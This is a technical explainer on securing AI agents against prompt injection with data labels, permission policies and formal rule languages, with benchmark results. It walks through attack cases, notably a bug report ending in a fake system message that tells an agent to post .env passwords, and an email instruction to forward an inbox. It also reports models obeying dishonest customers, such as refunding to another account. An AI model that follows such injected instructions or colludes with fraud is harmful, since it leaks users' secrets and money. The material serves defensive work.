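*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two basic checks. The first allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The second check limits what an agent can reveal after an attacker takes control of it, but doesn't prevent the takeover.

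### An agent that handles bug reports

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) applies labels to the data read by an agent that handles GitHub issues (bug reports). An attacker submits a report about a failed build and ends it with a fake system message telling the agent to read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, and post its contents as a public comment.

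The agent has four tools, for which its developer writes six values:

| Tool | What the developer writes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | The output is untrusted, and public if the repository is public | 2 |
| `read_file` | The output is trusted and private | 2 |
| `post_comment` | The tool accepts only public data | 1 |
| `write_file` | The tool doesn't accept untrusted data | 1 |

The developer also adds a configuration with five settings. One of them lists `read_issue` as a tool that may run regardless of what the agent has already read.

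The framework keeps a running label for everything the agent has read so far. If the model obeys the attacker, the label changes like this:

| Call | Running label before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| `read_file(".env")` | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| `post_comment` with the passwords | Untrusted, private | Blocked: the tool accepts only public data |
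| `write_file` | Untrusted, private | Blocked: the agent has read untrusted data |

Microsoft's configuration turns each block into a request for approval that names the tool and the label that triggered the block. The protection works even though the model never detects the attack.

Even with six values, the labels don't prevent every attack. According to Microsoft's text, the framework refuses `post_comment` whenever the agent has read something untrusted, but the code restricts it based only on confidentiality. So an attacker can't get the passwords but could make the agent post a harmful link. Giving `post_comment` the same restriction as `write_file` would prevent this, but because every issue is untrusted, the agent would then need approval for every comment.

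The labels also cause false alarms. The agent has `read_file` partly so that it can quote source code, but the developer has labelled every file private. A comment that quotes a file therefore needs approval even if the file is already public. The developer could label only `.env` and similar files private, but would then have to decide which files to include.

### Defaults for unlabelled data

If the developer had forgotten to label `read_file`, the outcome would have depended on the default. In May 2026 Microsoft wrote that its framework treated the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Under that default, the passwords would have counted as public, and the agent would have posted the comment. Microsoft asked users whether they wanted a stricter default.

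Microsoft's documentation now gives the default labels as untrusted and public, and says that a tool the developer forgot to label therefore "fails closed rather than open". This is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, where "public" is the permissive value, so the framework would still let the agent post the passwords.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, propose a different default. Their system, whose name stands for Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra, marks unlabelled data as unknown and blocks an action only if the missing label matters to it. Suppose an agent calls an unlabelled tool, `get_orders`, which returns a customer's orders, and then tries to email them to a stranger:

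| Default | Assumption about `get_orders` | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's tool flags | It may destroy data and deals with outside parties | A platform that applies the default asks before `get_orders` runs, but no flag marks the orders as confidential |
| Agent Framework, May 2026 | Its output is trusted and public | Both calls run, and the orders leave the company |
| Agent Framework, current documentation | Its output is untrusted and public | The orders leave unless the email tool refuses untrusted data |
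| APPA | Its output is unknown | `get_orders` runs, but the email waits until APPA can establish who may read the orders |

APPA's default causes fewer interruptions than MCP's worst case. If the agent only draws a chart of the orders, no check depends on the missing label, so nobody has to approve anything.

This works only if the email tool declares a requirement to check. APPA allows any call that meets all of the tool's declared requirements, so it would allow every call to an upload tool that declares none. Developers should therefore annotate the tools that send data out before the tools that read it.

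### Partial labels and casts

APPA takes the unknown value and the runtime cast from gradual typing. It records what the agent has read as a partial label, which consists of the label established so far and a list of sources whose labels are missing. With *R* for the permitted readers and *U* for the unlabelled sources, two partial labels combine as

(*R*₁, *U*₁) and (*R*₂, *U*₂) → (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *U*₁ ∪ *U*₂).

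The full version also has a level of trust, for which APPA keeps the lower of the two values.

Suppose Alex's agent reads Priya's email and then a page from an unlabelled wiki. Its partial label is ({Alex, Priya}, {wiki}). An email to Marco would fail whatever the wiki's label is, because Marco is not one of the established readers. Whether the agent may email Priya depends on the wiki's label.

APPA then runs a cast, a routine the company has registered to supply missing labels. This one might look up who is allowed to open the page. If it returns {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the email goes out. If it returns {Alex}, or if the company has registered no suitable cast, APPA blocks the email.

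Every cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may return. For example, a company could let a classifier guess the label of a wiki page but set the ceiling at "employees only". A wrong guess might then expose the page to the wrong employee but not to an outsider.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no cast can make the established label more permissive, because APPA only intersects the cast's answer with the readers it already has. They call this a no-laundering result. They also prove that, if the casts are sound, APPA never allows an action that it would block if every tool were labelled correctly.

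For reader lists, let *r* be the readers that the cast returns and *r*\* the correct readers. A sound cast may omit correct readers but never adds incorrect ones, so *r* ⊆ *r*\*. Then *R* ∩ *r* ⊆ *R* ∩ *r*\*, so anyone who passes the check with the cast's list would also pass it with the correct list. A missing label can therefore cause extra blocks but no extra leaks.

The assumption that casts are sound is hard to meet. If a cast returns "everyone" for a page that only Alex and Priya may read, Marco can receive the page unless the ceiling prevents it. Text rarely shows who may read it, so someone has to write a routine that finds out. However, a single routine for a company's document store could replace labels on many tools.

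### How well labels stop attacks

Agent Framework's labels come from FIDES, a research system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings, mostly using the model GPT-4o. There, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks, and none succeeded against an agent with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few successes despite the checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and found that they included calls the checks had blocked and messages the rules allowed.

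The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas developers don't know in advance where attacks will come from. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right.

The checks also stopped legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

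| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the loss by hiding untrusted data from the main model. It stores the data under a name such as `read_emails_0`, and the main model can pass that name to other tools without seeing the contents. A second model, which has no tools, can summarise the data. With GPT-4o, which sometimes confused the names, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with checks. With the stronger model o1, the difference was about 16 points.

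*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should be compared by how many human approvals each needs. It objects to comparing these agents with an unrestricted one because, in practice, people have to approve many of the unrestricted agent's actions. Basic checks on the labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. An agent that knew the labels and planned around them needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. These figures assume that a person would approve every request in a successful run.

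AgentDojo is no longer a hard test of security. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, followed none of AgentDojo's attacks in 160 runs. They tested APPA on the 24 tasks in AgentThreatBench and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios they wrote themselves. In one scenario, the agent has to summarise a whistleblower's complaint for a supervisor without revealing who made it. They ran three models, each with a normal prompt and with one that encouraged it to follow instructions hidden in the data.

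The experiment had 6,600 runs, of which 1,320 used APPA with its protections on. No attack succeeded in those 1,320 runs, and APPA completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt:

| System | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: successful attacks | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 64.2–76.7% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
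| APPA with permissive rules | 82.5–95.8% | 2.5–69.2% | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| Two FIDES configurations | 24.2–74.2% | 0–30.8% | 36–46% | 26–35% |

Many of the attacks succeeded when the rules were permissive, so they were real threats. But the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be.

The comparison with FIDES covers only two configurations, which Kravchenko and colleagues set up themselves using Agent Framework. Neither had rules for several things that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a file to exactly the right people or sending it only once. A developer who added such rules might get much better results. Bench-Corp also favours APPA because its designers built it to exercise APPA's mechanisms.

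A smaller test shows the value of reader lists. Agents had to deliver records to authorised recipients and withhold them from others. APPA blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries and completed 24 of the 30 authorised ones. Both FIDES configurations blocked all 60 deliveries because they did not track who was allowed to receive each record.

Some leaks are possible even with perfect labels. FIDES tracks where data moves, but an attacker who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the confidential data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because preventing them would mean blocking nearly every outgoing call after the agent had read anything confidential.

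### What labels demand of developers

Most MCP servers supply no labels. Microsoft offers a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and a server and adds them. For each tool, somebody has to provide three things:

- a schema that describes the structure of the tool's output;
- a Python function that works out the output's labels from the labels of the arguments;
- a policy that decides when the tool may run, either written for the tool or chosen from a built-in set.

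Servers in the random sample from the MCP registry averaged about 14 tools, so a typical server would need about 42 such items. Setting all four MCP flags on the same tools would take about 56 true-or-false values. Each flag takes seconds to write, though, whereas writing a labelling function requires understanding what the tool does with its input.

Developers also have to write the policies carefully. Microsoft's example for posting to a Teams channel looks up the channel's members and, if any of them isn't a permitted reader, asks the user. But it skips this check if the agent has read only trusted data. The policy stops an attacker from using the tool to leak a secret, but the model can still leak one by mistakenly picking the wrong channel.

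Labels become more restrictive as a run proceeds, since combining them can only remove readers or lower trust. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a call has failed a check on trust or recipients, nothing the agent reads later can make it pass. One unnecessary call can therefore restrict what the agent may do for the rest of the run. In one of the Slack tasks, FIDES fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the right one. The list was untrusted, and the task failed.

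Developers can at least find such problems before their users do. Microsoft's framework has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so a developer can see what the rules would have stopped and correct the rules.

### Reducing the work

The author of an MCP server can write the labels once for everyone who uses it. GitHub's MCP server can now label data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private repositories as private and trusted. A developer turns this on with one line of configuration. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), which documents the labels, notes that a separate service has to enforce them.

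GitHub's scheme relies on the rough assumption that content in private repositories can be trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's message into one, any instructions hidden in the message would also count as trusted. An agent also has to trust the server that supplies the labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts labels among the components that must be correct for any guarantee to hold, so labels from an unknown server are no more reliable than its flags.

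Platforms could also derive simple policies from the flags that MCP already has. Microsoft suggests these:

| Flags on the tool | Policy |
|---|---|
| Read-only, not open-world | Always allow |
| Read-only, open-world | Allow if all the arguments are public |
| Destructive | Ask the user |

The platform would label the output of open-world tools as untrusted and the output of tools that require a login as private. This takes no extra work if a server's flags are accurate. However, none of the three policies covers an email tool, which is neither read-only nor destructive by the protocol's definition. Applying the test for public arguments to every open-world tool would fix this. The labels also have the same weaknesses as the flags they are derived from, so an invitation that a stranger adds to a private calendar would not be labeled untrusted.

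An agent can read risky data in an isolated sub-task to keep its running label from becoming too strict. In APPA, the agent starts a copy of itself with the same history and label. The copy might read a public bug report and return only a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and the name of a component. APPA then discards the copy's history, and the main agent keeps its original label if the company has decided to trust answers in that form. FIDES can also have its second model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting.

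Such narrow answers leave little room for an attacker's instructions, but they can still be false. For example, a malicious report could make the copy describe a severe bug as minor. Discarding the copy also doesn't undo its outside actions, such as sending a message.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA fully completed 88 per cent of Bench-Corp tasks when it could use sub-tasks and 56.5 per cent when it could not. When Kravchenko and colleagues kept sub-tasks but removed APPA's suggestions for getting past a block, such as requesting approval for a single call, it completed 35 per cent. No attack succeeded with either feature removed.

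A person can also vouch for data instead of approving each action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user confirms that the email is trustworthy, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. This reduces approval fatigue but makes that single decision more important, because a user who misses an instruction hidden in the email approves that too.

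### Experimental releases in 2026

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental, opt-in feature in the Python version of Agent Framework. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support behind the `FIDES_IFC` setting, but only for selected tools from GitHub's own server. Microsoft reports that GitHub's agentic workflows handle labels similarly. Microsoft also plans to propose adding labels and policies to MCP.

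Labels were still experimental when Microsoft released version 1.26.0 of its Agent Framework on 13 November. The release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), describe a new option in the security configuration as experimental. Recent fixes make the framework block a tool whose policy is invalid (version 1.25.0) and treat messages from a saved conversation cautiously if their origin isn't recorded (version 1.26.0).

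A survey of 21 agent systems in April 2026 found none that let users label sources as trusted or untrusted. The later releases let developers do so, but Microsoft's announcements don't report how many have tried it or how often they label their data correctly.

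## Rule languages for agents, and models that draft the rules

Data labels can't express every company rule. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds only for orders a manager has already approved. A destructive flag on the `refund` tool can trigger a prompt before every call, but it can't specify who must approve or which order the approval covers. A rule language lets a developer set conditions on a call's arguments (such as the order number), the sequence of events, and state, meaning facts stored outside the conversation (such as who placed the order). Software then checks each tool call against the rules.

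### One requirement in two rule languages

In words, the requirement is "refund only after a manager approves this order". Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. A developer could write:

```
rule @refund_needs_approval
trigger refund
check !manager_approved_this_order
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so AgentSpec stops the agent whenever it tries to call `refund` without a manager's approval. The rule is short because the code that checks for approval is in `manager_approved_this_order`, a Python function that somebody has to write. The function examines the run so far and returns true or false.

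Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can refer directly to earlier calls. If the agent requests approval through a tool called `ask_manager`, the rule is:

```
before(refund(order_id=o), True,
       a:ask_manager(order_id=p),
       p == o && output(a) == "approved")
```

`True` means that the rule covers every refund. Before each one, the agent must have called `ask_manager` for the same order and received the answer "approved". Agent-C translates this into a logical formula about the steps of the run:

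∀*t* [ tool(*t*) = refund ⇒ ∃*s* < *t* ( tool(*s*) = ask_manager ∧ order(*s*) = order(*t*) ∧ output(*s*) = "approved" ) ]

In other words, for every step *t* with a refund, there must be an earlier step *s* with a matching approval. A short run shows the effect:

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ask_manager(17)`, which returns "approved" | Allowed |
| 2 | `refund(17)` | Allowed |
| 3 | `refund(18)` | Blocked: nobody has approved order 18 |
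| 4 | `refund(17)` again | Allowed |

Step 4 shows that the English requirement is ambiguous about whether one approval covers one refund or several, while the rule allows any number.

### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, action

AgentSpec can check its rules before an action, after a change in the agent's surroundings, and when the agent finishes. If a rule's conditions hold, AgentSpec stops the agent, asks the user, runs a preset action or tells the model to reconsider. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

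Wang and colleagues wrote 25 AgentSpec rules for an agent that runs Python code and tested them on 750 dangerous instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two of the 25 categories, the agent's code lacked the fault the agent had been told to include. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one warning in six was a false alarm.

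For simulated household robots, 12 rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. One rule about pouring covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The robots completed 54.3 per cent of safe tasks with the rules, down from 58.6 per cent without them. The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the code agent lasted 25 seconds.

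Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. A company's developers would have to think of the risks themselves.

### Progent: a separate policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as that `send_slack_msg` may only send to `alice`. A rule checks one call at a time. To enforce the refund requirement, Progent would start with no permission to call `refund` and add permission for order 17 once a manager had approved it.

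Because different tasks need different permissions, a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for this.
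3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The model may be fooled into proposing permission to send email.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Progent tests this with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The restriction in step 3 passes, but the additions in steps 2 and 4 need approval, so an attacker can't silently expand the agent's permissions.

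With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, the benchmark Microsoft used for its data labels. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so these tests don't measure the value of the approval step. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which alone reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would see few requests. But newer models resist AgentDojo's attacks without any defence, so Progent would add less protection there today.

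*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that an attack hidden in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens the policies. The solver detects such an update, but somebody still has to refuse it. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

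### Agent-C: rules over the history of calls

Agent-C records every call with its arguments, its output and any relevant state. Before a new call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver to test whether the run could still satisfy all the rules. The test considers possible later calls because some rules depend on them. For example, if an agent must close every file it opens, it can open a file without breaking the rule, but it can't end the session with the file still open.

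If a call fails the test, the model has to try again. Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the call if the model's weights are public, but it has to request a whole new call from a commercial model.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays customers of a shop and an airline. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the company's policy:

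| Model and setting | Policy followed, without Agent-C | Policy followed, with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without Agent-C | Tasks completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The rules therefore did not reduce the number of completed tasks. They made more difference against dishonest customers. In 17 shop tests with such customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29 per cent of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. Without Agent-C, for example, it tried to send a refund to an account other than the one that had paid.

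The 100 per cent figures follow from Agent-C's design, which blocks any call that breaks a written rule. They don't show that the rules match the company's policy. Agent-C also needs the tools' developers to supply functions that look up state, such as which customer an order belongs to.

### Rules for whole procedures

Two systems from 2026 start from documents that companies already have. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the documentation of agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools, into rules that apply to a whole run. In one example, an agent estimated how a car's camera had moved and used the estimate to find moving objects. The documentation required checking the estimate before using it. The agent skipped this check but did check the final output, so each call looked correct on its own.

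On 152 runs labelled as compliant or not, VIGIL detected 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of its warnings were correct. Turning a document into exact rules can also reveal mistakes in it. VIGIL helped to find a defect in the written specifications of NVIDIA's skills, and the maintainer acknowledged the defect.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) converts procedural manuals into rules that guide an agent as well as block it. If a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking and the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the check. It also prevents the agent from finishing before a required booking has succeeded.

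MENTOR's checks are exact, but they use some inexact facts because tools often return ordinary text. A language model then has to decide, for instance, whether a reply confirms a booking. Yan's classifier of agent tools had the same weakness.

### How good drafted rules are

Most developers won't learn these languages, so researchers have had language models write the rules. A language model can start from the policy in English, whereas Houdini and Microsoft's inference tool for buffer annotations worked from code.

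Besides the tests of AgentSpec and Agent-C, two studies had models write rules in languages that companies already use for access control. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, used Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used Amazon's Cedar. The studies measured very different things:

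| Drafted rules | Model that drafted them | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec rules for household robots | OpenAI o1 | Agreement with a benchmark's danger labels | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Agent-C rules for the τ-bench shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Policy followed and tasks completed | 100% and 42.11%, the same as with hand-written rules |
| Rego rules from 372 English statements | The same model with one prompt and with a longer process | Whether the code compiled and passed a style check and tests | 15.3% correct with one prompt, 50.3% with the longer process |
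| Cedar rules for a medical agent | Gemini 3 Pro | How many recorded runs the rules blocked | 94–100% of runs that tried to change a record |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules flag. The o1 rules would therefore miss 29 per cent of dangerous cases. However, Wang and colleagues also report that the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of dangerous cases, which conflicts with the recall figure, so the true miss rate is uncertain.

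When told not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 wrote a rule that banned pouring altogether, even onto a houseplant. Another rule did not cover the danger of heating a kettle filled with wine. The rules drafted for the code agent caught 87.26 per cent of dangerous programs, but o1 sometimes protected only the files named in its examples and left similar ones exposed.

The Agent-C result is encouraging but narrow. As before, full compliance is weak evidence. The identical completion rate shows that Claude's rules were not noticeably too strict, even though they included some unnecessary checks. But Kamath and colleagues tested the rules with only one small agent model, Qwen3-8B, and only with honest customers, so a missing rule against fraud could have gone unnoticed.

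In the Rego study, the single-prompt baseline got 62.5 per cent of its deny policies wrong. Given a statement such as "Nurses are not allowed to change prescriptions", the model often wrote only that access is refused by default, without a rule that specifically refuses nurses. That code does refuse nurses, but they gain access if somebody later adds a rule that lets all clinical staff change prescriptions.

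Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's longer process first extracts who may do what, to which resource and under which conditions. It then restricts the model to names that the organisation uses and repairs common faults. This reduced the error rate for deny policies to 12.5 per cent. The sample may have been as small as eight policies, since 62.5 and 12.5 per cent are five eighths and one eighth. The statements also concerned human users more than agents. Code counted as correct if it passed the tests, which Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy distinguish from matching the policy's full intent.

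### Strict rules for a medical agent

Mondl and colleagues applied their Cedar rules to recorded runs of an agent that works with patient records. The English policy had 88 rules, and earlier researchers had turned 23 of them into checks by hand. Gemini 3 Pro wrote Cedar rules for more of the policy, and Claude Opus 4.7 added technical limits copied from the earlier researchers' code. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no Cedar rules, because they concerned what the agent says rather than which tools it calls.

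The high block rate is hard to count as a success because it includes ordinary tasks with no attack. In those tasks, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with the benchmark's standard tools tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a change. An agent in a recorded run can't respond to a block by asking for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how many tasks a live agent would have completed.

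Mondl and colleagues recognise this danger. They report from field testing that developers may disable protections entirely if the rules interfere too much with an agent's work.

Cedar also has no memory of earlier calls. To enforce confirmation, Mondl and colleagues wrote other software that reads the conversation and sets a value called `pending_write_confirmed`, which the Cedar rule then checks. If that software mistakes "I'm not sure" for a yes, the Cedar rule will allow the change.

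### Repairing rules from labelled runs

People can also correct rules by labelling an agent's runs safe or unsafe. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to repair hand-written AgentSpec rules. A logic-learning program, not a language model, chooses the changes.

Suppose a rule flags every program that uses the network, and people have labelled nine of the flagged runs safe. AutoSpec looks for a condition that separates these runs from the unsafe ones. All nine used a package manager, a program that downloads software components, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It then finds an unsafe run that the rule missed because the program reached the network by an unusual route, so it adds a second rule for programs that read passwords and contact an outside computer.

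Ma and colleagues used 291 runs and scored the rules with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For code, F1 rose from 0.698 to 0.980, mostly because false alarms fell from 31 to 2. For household robots, it rose from 0.493 to 0.933, and missed dangers fell from 35 to 3.

These scores are probably too high. Ma and colleagues say they tested the repaired rules on runs kept out of the repair, but the error counts for the robots imply that the test included all 52 unsafe robot runs in the collection. Some test runs must therefore also have guided the repair. For code, the counts imply that the original rules were tested on 38 unsafe runs and the repaired rules on 48. GPT-5.1-Codex also produced the safe code runs, with instructions to avoid the features that the rules look for.

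The labelled runs limit how good a repair can be. If none of them installs a malicious package, the exception for package managers looks harmless even though an attacker can use it.

### Errors that a program can find

Software can catch many mistakes in a drafted rule before anyone reads it. These are possible faults in a draft of the refund rule:

| Fault | Can a program find it? |
|---|---|
| The rule refers to `refnd`, a tool that doesn't exist | Yes, from the list of tools |
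| It applies only to refunds below zero | Yes, if the tool accepts only positive amounts, because the rule can then never fire |
| Another rule forbids the agent to call `ask_manager` | Yes, because no refund can satisfy both rules |
| It accepts approval for a different order | Only if somebody has stated that the orders must match |
| It allows two refunds after one approval | Only if somebody has stated that each refund needs its own approval |

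Mondl and colleagues use Cedar's own tools to find contradictions and rules that never fire, and return the errors to the model for another attempt. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using a solver to search for any case in which the drafted rules permit something that a preset safety condition forbids. This search could find the last two faults in the table, but somebody has to choose the conditions. In *ActGov*, administrators also have to confirm the drafted rules before the company uses them.

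Another model can check the meaning of a draft, though less reliably. Mondl and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash for this. In MENTOR, one model translates the manual while another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. If the rules and a label conflict, the two models discuss the case, and a third decides if they still disagree. Two models can agree because they misread the manual in the same way, and Anand and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't prove the rules capture every requirement.

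Experts make such errors too. In the τ-bench shop, a refund must go to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card" in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' hand-written Agent-C rule accepts any payment method whose name contains `gift_card`. Unless another rule or the tool itself checks who owns the card, a dishonest customer could send the refund to somebody else's card. The rule is valid, contradicts nothing and fires when it should. A person can find the fault only by comparing the rule with the English policy and noticing the word "existing".

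### From writing to reviewing

Drafting therefore replaces much of the work of writing with the work of reviewing. Let *w* be the time it takes to write a rule by hand, *v* the time to read a draft, *p* the share of drafts that need correction and *f* the time to correct one. Drafting saves time when

*v* + *pf* < *w*.

If writing a rule by hand takes 20 minutes, reading a draft takes 5 (*v*), correcting a faulty one takes 10 (*f*), and half the drafts are wrong (*p*), the average time per rule falls from 20 minutes to 10. Automatic checks lower *p* and *f* because the model can fix many faults before a person sees the draft. But the formula holds only if the reviewer notices every remaining error. A reviewer who skims makes *v* very small but leaves the errors in place.

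The studies of drafted rules provide little evidence on how well people review such rules. Practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules as easier to interpret than a neural classifier, but that doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong rule. Schiller's small study of contracts gives some reason for concern, since one of its two developers accepted a suggested contract that was false. Reviewing safety rules may be harder, because the most serious error is often a missing rule.

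Kamath and colleagues argue that having models draft formal rules lets people who can't write them use them. Recent progress supports this view, because models have improved greatly since o1 and already do much of the work of formal proof. Rules can also be useful when nobody reads them. In Progent's main tests, the policies GPT-4o wrote stopped nearly all the attacks, though nobody had read any of them.

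The opposing worry is that companies will end up with many rules that nobody has read, and trust them because a solver enforces them perfectly. Such rules can be too weak, like the Rego drafts that left out nurses, or too strict, like the Cedar rules that blocked nearly every change to a patient's record. Somebody soon notices when rules are too strict, because the agent stops working, but a missing prohibition causes no visible problem until an agent does something the prohibition would have prevented.

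How much review a draft needs should therefore depend on what it can change. A drafted rule that only removes permissions can interrupt work but can't expose new data, so a company could reasonably try it without review, as long as the rule doesn't remove another safeguard in exchange. A person should read any draft that grants a permission, adds an exception or replaces human approval. Progent's solver already separates these cases when a policy changes.

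Reviewers could also judge examples instead of reading code. When a solver finds that a new policy allows more than the old one, it can usually produce a specific call that only the new policy allows. A shop manager who can't read Agent-C's notation can still say whether the agent should be allowed to refund order 17 twice after one approval.

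## A minimal specification worked through on an example agent

Every company would need its own refund rules, and somebody would have to review each one. Some safety questions take much less work to answer, such as whether an attacker could use an agent to steal private data. That depends mainly on what the agent's tools can do, and four short answers per tool describe this well enough for a program to check. The four-field specification below is a new proposal based on the evidence about flags, labels and rules, and nobody has tested it in this exact form.

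### Four fields for each tool

| Field | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | What can a call change? | Read, reversible change, irreversible change, unknown |
| Untrusted text | Can the result contain text that an outsider wrote? | Yes, no, unknown |
| Private data | Can the result contain data that outsiders shouldn't see? | Yes, no, unknown |
| Sends outside | Can a call carry information from the agent to an outsider? | Yes, no, unknown |

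"Unknown" means that nobody has answered the question, and a missing field means the same. The author of an MCP server could already publish the values as custom fields, although most platforms would ignore them:

```
"_meta": {
  "com.example/effect": "read",
  "com.example/untrustedText": "no",
  "com.example/privateData": "no",
  "com.example/sendsOutside": "unknown"
}
```

MCP's read-only and destructive flags come close to the effect field, but a destructive change isn't always irreversible. The other three fields have no flags of their own.

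Several people have proposed similar fields. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes a discussion in which MCP developers suggested `sensitiveHint` for private data, `egressHint` for tools that can send data out, and `reversibleHint` for changes that a user can undo. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, the newsletter reader who proposed a flag for private data also wanted `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`. The three effect values resemble the ranks that *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives to reads, changes with a practical way to undo them, and changes without one. Wei and Xiong put payments and disclosures in the last group, so sending an email counts as irreversible.

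### Checking for the lethal trifecta

The last three fields match the three conditions in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. Willison explains that together they let an attacker steal private data, because language models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably identify where those instructions came from. Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft. A tool's developer usually can't know whether all three hold, because that depends on the agent's other tools.

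A program can work it out from the fields. For each condition, it combines the values of all the tools:

- The result is "yes" if at least one tool has "yes".
- It is "no" if every tool has "no".
- Otherwise it is "unknown".

The trifecta result is "yes" if the results for untrusted text, private data and sending outside are all "yes", "no" if any of them is "no", and "unknown" otherwise.

This check is sound because it returns "no" only when every tool lacks the same condition. Filling in an unknown value never reverses a "yes" or a "no", so a developer can stop once the program gives either answer.

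### An invoice agent with four tools

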